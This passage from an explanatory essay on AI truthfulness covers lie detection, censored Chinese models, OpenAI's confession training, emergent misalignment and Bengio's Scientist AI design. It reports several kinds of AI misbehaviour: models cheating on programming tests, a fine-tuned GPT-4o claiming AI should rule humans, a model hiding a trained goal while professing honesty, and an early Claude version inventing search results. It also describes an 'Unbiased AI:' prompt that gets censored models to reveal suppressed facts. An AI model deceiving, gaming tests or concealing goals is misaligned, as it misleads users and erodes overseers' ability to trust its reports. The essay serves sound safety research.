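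Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect lies. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method, which used a model with honesty training as the judge, scored 0.88. Quoting a model's own statement back to it and asking whether it was false scored 0.82 on average, so training a model to tell a certain lie had not taught it to defend that lie elsewhere. But the researchers hadn't tried hard to produce models that would, and a model that lied consistently would be harder to catch.

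A detector could also be wrong about most of the statements it flags, even if it rarely flags honest ones, because most statements aren't lies. Most of the detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's replies to ordinary requests, though some of the flagged replies did contain errors. If 1% of replies were lies, and a detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest replies, about six in seven of the flagged replies would be honest.

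Developers might also want to use a lie detector to set the reward in training. Wang and colleagues didn't test this and don't know whether it would work. The theorem applies to a detector that reads only a model's statements, because such a detector is another evaluator. Training this way might remove the lies or leave only those the detector misses.

### Models that developers trained to censor

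Lies that researchers plant in a model may be easier to remove than lies that come from ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies models from Chinese companies. These models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false claims when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs. But they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

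The researchers chose 90 test questions that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, tended to answer inaccurately. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had a Google model check them. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it. Before fine-tuning, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on honesty examples like those of Wang and colleagues, it revealed 73%. The training data had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself.

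But the training may have changed more than the models' honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of chat questions and answers, also made the models more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. When the researchers kept the same questions but used answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, honesty scores fell. Adding unrelated chat examples to the prompt also helped. The extra material may simply have disrupted the models' censoring.

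The strongest prompt replaced the usual chat format with a transcript in which a censored Chinese AI answers a question. The transcript was followed by a comment that a more objective AI would answer differently, and the model continued from "Unbiased AI:". The prompt also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Its success fits the idea that models imitate kinds of speaker, because the model had the facts and the prompt introduced a speaker who would state them.

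A censored model judged its own answers, presented as another model's, nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Its developers had changed what it says about the censored subjects in conversation without removing its ability to recognise false statements about them. However, no method eliminated false answers.

The study can't show what happens when everyone is wrong, because its answer key consists of one American model's answers about Chinese politics, checked by another model. The key is sound enough for well-documented events such as the Tiananmen protests. But if both models had got a question wrong, the study would have counted an honest answer from a Chinese model as a falsehood.

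### Paying a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described another approach, in which a model writes a confession after answering. The confession lists the instructions the model had to follow, states whether it followed them, and reports any shortcuts or doubts. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

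OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, because the model often confessed even without the training.

Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removes a reason to lie. With a single reward, a model that admits a shortcut may lose points for the answer, so training teaches it not to admit the shortcut. But a confession doesn't undo the shortcut, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. A model that believes a popular misconception will state it and then honestly report that it did nothing wrong.

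The judge also has to recognise an honest confession. OpenAI argues that admitting a fault is usually easier than inventing a story that convinces the judge, so the model should learn honesty first. That seems plausible when the judge can see the cheating in the code. When it can't, a denial goes unpenalised and may even score better than a confession. The approach therefore depends on training favouring the honest solution over a dishonest one that the judge would score as highly, a preference that the impossibility theorem leaves open.

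### Bad answers in one field can spread to others

What a model learns in one field can affect its behaviour in unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the reply contained code with a security flaw, without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model also gave more false answers than the original on TruthfulQA. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

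In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the replies contained the same code. Training on these examples didn't have the same effect, so the bad code alone wasn't the cause. The effect seems to have depended on the replies harming a user who had no reason to expect it, and the model may have learned to imitate a speaker who does that.

Researchers at OpenAI later found similar effects after training models on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. A few hundred good examples could largely reverse these effects. The effects resemble those in the earlier experiment by Joshi and colleagues, in which training a model on false answers to some TruthfulQA questions led it to answer unrelated ones falsely.

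This gives developers who want a truthful model reason to worry about rewarding false answers, even in a narrow field. Rewarding flattery over accurate product advice might weaken truthfulness elsewhere. But the evidence is indirect. In these experiments, nearly every training example was bad, and the models could probably recognise the answers as bad. A grader's honest mistakes are rarer, and a model that shares the grader's mistake has no sign that the rewarded answer is false. It may then learn the error without taking on the character of someone who misleads people.

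If bad conduct can spread from a few examples, good conduct might too. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained models on examples about deceptive instructions. The models also became more open about coded messages and hidden goals, although the spread was far from complete.

### Describing honesty as a value

Anthropic tries to use this in training Claude. The constitution it published in January 2026 mostly explains what the company values and why, and contains few fixed rules. Anthropic reasons that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it a broad lesson that nobody intended. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

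The constitution treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it talks to, even with white lies such as claiming to love a gift that one dislikes. One reason the document gives is that people will rely more and more on what AI systems tell them. Claude also helps turn the document into training material by writing texts about it, writing conversations in which it matters, and ranking possible replies.

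Two things suggest that this could work. First, Slocum and colleagues found that training on many consistent documents can make a model treat a claim as true and use it in indirect tasks, so documents about Claude's character might affect more than how it describes itself. Second, a reason may apply to cases that a rule doesn't mention. A rule against inventing citations doesn't cover inventing a test result, but a model that has learned why people need to be able to rely on it has a reason to avoid both.

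But a model could learn the sentence "Claude doesn't deceive people", repeat it when asked, and still deceive someone in a situation like those where its training text or rewards favoured deception. The model with the hidden goal, for example, told users that it strove for complete honesty while concealing what the researchers had trained it to do.

Casademunt and colleagues, citing Anthropic's November 2025 report, recount that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up an account of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify. That version was unfinished, and the incident came before Anthropic published the constitution, so it isn't evidence against the document. It does show that a model can know both the truth and that nobody will check.

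To find out what the constitution contributes, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes the document and the material based on it. They would then need a test where they know the graders used in training are wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a suitable example, in which a model learns to judge code from an engineer who labels all the training code correctly but would miss certain subtle flaws. Better experts, whose labels never enter the training, could prepare code with those flaws. An honest model would report the flaws it can detect, while a model that imitates the engineer would approve the code. To rule out ignorance, the researchers would also have to show that each copy can find the flaws, for instance by asking it to write an input that makes the code fail.

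## Would marking claims as claims in the training data help?

Ordinary pretraining text doesn't mark "a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck" as something people merely claim. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose changing the text before training starts. Their design, the Scientist AI, would record most sentences as claims by somebody and estimate which claims are true. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it.

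### From a web page to a released answer

In the first stage, a program rewrites every source as two kinds of records. The first kind, a communication act, records that a certain author stated something at a certain place and time, for example that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true record that somebody said hello. The second kind is written as a plain fact, without a speaker, and is used only for measurements, the results of computations and proven statements.

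The system also uses factual form for hypotheses, such as "the Earth is accelerating upwards". Their truth is a latent variable, which the system has to infer because nobody has observed it.

The second stage trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability of such statements. The Predictor approximates the Bayesian posterior, which comes from assigning a prior probability to every possible account of the world and updating on all the records by Bayes' rule. An exact calculation is infeasible for so many statements. A second model, the Explainer, helps by proposing unobserved statements that might explain the records. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer's proposals must include the statement that the claim is true.

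In the third stage, ordinary program code controls which answers to release. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the code withholds the answer.

### Three guidebooks and a bridge

Suppose guidebook A states that a bridge is more than 200 metres long, while guidebooks B and C state that it isn't. B may have copied C. The three books also state whether each of four other bridges is longer than 200 metres, and the data include surveyors' measurements of those four. A is right about all four. B and C are right about the same three and wrong about the fourth.

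To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a careful book is right 90% of the time and a careless one is right 60% of the time. Assume also that, beforehand, each book is equally likely to be careful or careless, B is as likely as not to have copied everything from C, and each bridge is as likely as not to be over 200 metres.

1. A's record has a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if A is careful and 0.6⁴ = 0.130 if it is careless. A therefore has an 84% chance of being careful and an 85% chance of being right about the next bridge.
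2. C's record has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073 if C is careful and 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.086 if it is careless. C has a 46% chance of being careful and a 74% chance of being right about the next bridge.
3. If B copied C, B's four answers were certain to match. If B worked independently, they had only about an 8% chance of matching C's exactly. The match raises the probability of copying from 50% to 93%.
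4. If B copied C, only A and C count as evidence about the disputed bridge, and it has a 67% chance of being over 200 metres. If B worked independently, its answer counts too, and the chance falls to 42%.

Combining the two cases gives 66%, which favors the one book over the two that disagree with it. Like truth-discovery methods, the calculation estimates truth and reliability together, but it starts with some verified answers and allows for copying from the beginning.

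The Scientist AI would have to learn these steps, since they wouldn't be programmed in. The Explainer would have to propose statements such as "B copied C" and "A is careful", and the network would have to give them consistent probabilities. The result also depends heavily on the training data.

| Change to the example | Probability that the bridge is over 200 metres |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| 10% chance of copying beforehand | 61% |
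| 1% chance of copying beforehand | 48% |
| No surveys of the other four bridges | 47% |
| One wrong survey, which makes A look wrong and B and C right | 28% |

### Why explaining might beat imitating

An ordinary language model lowers its penalty by predicting the guidebooks' text. The Predictor has to do this too, but it treats whether the bridge is short as a separate question from whether guidebook B states that it is, and a user can ask the first question directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as learning from human text by explaining it instead of imitating it.

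Bengio and colleagues expect facts to help explain text because one fact can account for many claims. The fact that a compound is poisonous explains why warnings about it appear in textbooks and hospital records, and in several languages. A system that knew only how each kind of author tends to write would need a separate explanation for each warning. Facts also constrain one another. If two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be accurate, but their claims can't both be true.

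This is less convincing for popular misconceptions. People's belief that broken mirrors bring bad luck explains why they say so at least as well as actual bad luck from mirrors would. An ideal Bayesian calculation would then give those claims little weight and rely on everything else known about mirrors. A network that only approximates the calculation might not distinguish the belief from the fact. Krestnikov's models, for example, learned a consistent false rule about as easily as correct mathematics. Those models had no verified answers to show which was correct, whereas the Scientist AI would have them in some subjects.

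The network also has to learn what the factual form means. It could interpret "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X". Bengio and colleagues expect this misreading to conflict with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. But well-informed people usually accept a paraphrase of what they believe and reject its negation, so only measurements would clearly expose the error, and only where those people are wrong. A few verified facts that contradict expert opinion could therefore be more useful than thousands that agree with it.

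Bengio and colleagues treat both expectations as assumptions that still need testing. They suggest asking the system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or a fact, then comparing its answers. Such tests would be most informative in subjects where the training data contain few direct measurements.

### An honest answer can be wrong

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. An honest answer in this sense depends on the prior, the data and the range of explanations the system can consider, not on what would happen if people believed it. It can still be wrong. In the bridge example, 66% and 48% are both honest answers about the same bridge because they follow from different priors.

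The network's answers can be wrong for two reasons. The posterior can be far from the truth because the data are poor or the prior is bad, and the network can be far from the posterior because it had too little computing power. Bengio and colleagues prove that the second problem rarely leads to overconfidence if the network is trained enough. Answers where the network gives a statement more than 95% probability and the posterior gives it less than 90% become vanishingly rare. However, the proof assumes that the network converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask, so the result adds little to that assumption.

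### Why training ignores the consequences of answers

If developers rewarded a system for published forecasts that came true, training could favour forecasts that cause what they predict, such as a forecast of a bank's failure that starts a run on the bank. The Scientist AI's developers would therefore train it on a dataset fixed in advance. They couldn't use what happened after a version of the Predictor released its answers to reward that version or choose it over another, but they could record those events in a larger dataset for a later training run.

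The Predictor would still learn to predict the effects of its own answers. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance that a bank will fail keeps depositors calm, so the chance is in fact 5%, while publishing 90% starts a run that makes it 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. The code that releases forecasts would have to select one using rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

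Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained this way is very unlikely to deceive people in a sustained and harmful way. Their main theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and *C* is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. Nobody can calculate either number in practice.

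To illustrate why *R* might be small, they describe a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might take 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the other errors, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, though, and real errors often share a cause. For example, mistakenly believing that a certain kind of flattery is harmless could produce thousands of wrong judgements.

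### Can a system care about truth without wanting anything?

If the design worked, the Predictor would care about truth in the modest sense of having a stable tendency to follow the evidence, which doesn't require it to want anything. Bengio describes the goal as "pure knowledge machines" in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

But people who care about truth usually also look for it, which the Predictor wouldn't do. It would estimate a 66% chance that the bridge is over 200 metres and not investigate further, even if a surveyor could settle the question in an afternoon. Separate code could search for more evidence and pass it through the rewriting stage before the Predictor used it. Any truth-seeking would then depend on the rules in that code. A human scientist chooses questions and runs experiments, so the name "Scientist AI" fits the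 whole system better than it fits the Predictor alone.

A good reason for this division is that a system that wanted its predictions to be accurate might try to make the world more predictable, or to stop people from switching it off. A system that tracked the truth without wanting to would have no reason to do either, but it also wouldn't correct gaps in its data on its own.

### Sorting claims from facts

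Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting stage must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. The Flat Earth website is an easy case, but a table of blood pressures in a medical journal is harder because it could count as measurements or as a claim by the researchers who published it. Bengio and colleagues would include observations from medical studies as direct evidence and treat people's statements of scientific theories as claims. But researchers occasionally invent data, and instruments fail. "The rain gauge read zero" is a safer record than "it didn't rain", because the gauge may have jammed.

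One example of a verified fact in this design is "The Earth orbits the Sun". This is true, but astronomers inferred it from many observations, and someone building such a system in 1543 might well have written the opposite as a fact. The design therefore still relies on someone's judgement of what is true, though for far fewer statements than ordinary labelling does.

Recording a false statement as a fact can do more damage than a false web page, because the calculation treats facts in the data as certain. In the bridge example, one wrong survey lowers the probability from 66% to 28%. Recording nearly everything as a claim avoids such mistakes, but it leaves fewer facts for judging sources and establishing what "true" means. Without any surveys, the probability is 47%. Bengio and colleagues recommend this cautious default, along with checks on data quality and greater uncertainty where the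 data may contain errors.

A language model would probably have to do most of the sorting, since no team of people could rewrite a whole web crawl. This task is easier than the one Musk proposed for Grok, because a program can recognise that a sentence is somebody's claim without determining whether it is right. If Grok wrongly corrects a document, the original statement disappears from the training text, whereas the Scientist AI's data would keep it with its author and date.

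Marking claims also avoids some disputes over labels. A developer doesn't have to decide whether "the death penalty is wrong" is true to record that a politician said it. But a user may still ask whether it is wrong, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system would find moral truth. Their argument for accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

### Accurate records can still mislead

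Someone could distort the results without adding a false record. Leaving out the fourth bridge, which B and C got wrong, would make all three guidebooks look equally reliable. The probability that the disputed bridge is over 200 metres would then fall below 50%. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody choose the data adversarially, so their analysis doesn't cover such attacks.

Recording claims as claims should offer some protection against planted falsehoods. If one person publishes the same claim on 1,000 websites, the records show only that 1,000 sites made it. The protection depends on recognising that the sites have a common origin.

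Selection can also cause problems when nobody intends to deceive. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a web crawl may contain too little of what reliable sources say. The design includes variables for how the data were collected, so in principle the system could account for this, but it would have to learn what was missing.

The prior matters most when evidence is scarce. People who start from different reasonable priors should reach similar answers after thousands of independent observations, but with only three guidebooks, changing the initial probability of copying from 50% to 1% changes which answer is more probable. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours explanations with short descriptions and gives at least some probability to a correct account of the world.

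### A reply to the impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states that its results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers. The theorem concerns training that rewards answers an evaluator considers right. Such training can't distinguish an honest model from one that predicts the evaluator's judgments.

Bengio and colleagues could reply that their training has no such evaluator. In the weather example, the developers conclude from a jammed rain gauge that the day was sunny. The Predictor's target for "the day was sunny" would be its probability given all the records, including any evidence that the gauge had jammed. "The developers concluded that the day was sunny" would be a different statement with its own probability. A network that gave both statements the same probability would miss its target, so the training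 would distinguish honesty from imitation.

They could add that the theorem covers single assertions, whereas the Predictor reports probabilities. Proper scoring rules can reward honest probabilities, but no such rule elicits only the most likely answer. This distinction doesn't help much with hidden facts, because scoring requires the true outcome, and nobody has observed whether the sun was shining.

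The first reply is stronger, but it depends on a training objective that Bengio and colleagues require but do not construct. The objective must reach its minimum only when every answer matches the posterior, which nobody can calculate. A practical version would probably check whether a sample of the network's probabilities is consistent with the records and with one another. A network that judged whether X is true by predicting what experts would conclude might pass all of those checks. Training would then not separate it from an honest network, and the theorem's problem would return.

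Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem. The Explainer has to state its reasons in words, which people can inspect, but the network might also contain information that it can't put into words.

### What exists so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. As of December 2026, LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of the full design. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

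TRT World reported that Bengio planned to start with open-source models and demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a much larger version. He also said that a system meant to monitor AI agents must be at least as smart as they are. Under the 2026 design, however, the final Predictor wouldn't start from a pretrained language model, because the safety argument depends on claims being marked as claims throughout the training data. LawZero would therefore need to rewrite an enormous amount of text and train a new model on it. Fine-tuning an existing model on marked text would be cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues think it could provide early evidence of whether the approach helps.

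In the closest existing experiment, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, models learned to discount definitions that carried an unreliable source's tag. This suggests that a network can learn to use source labels. But each alias had only one definition, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network can weigh conflicting claims or detect that one source has copied another.
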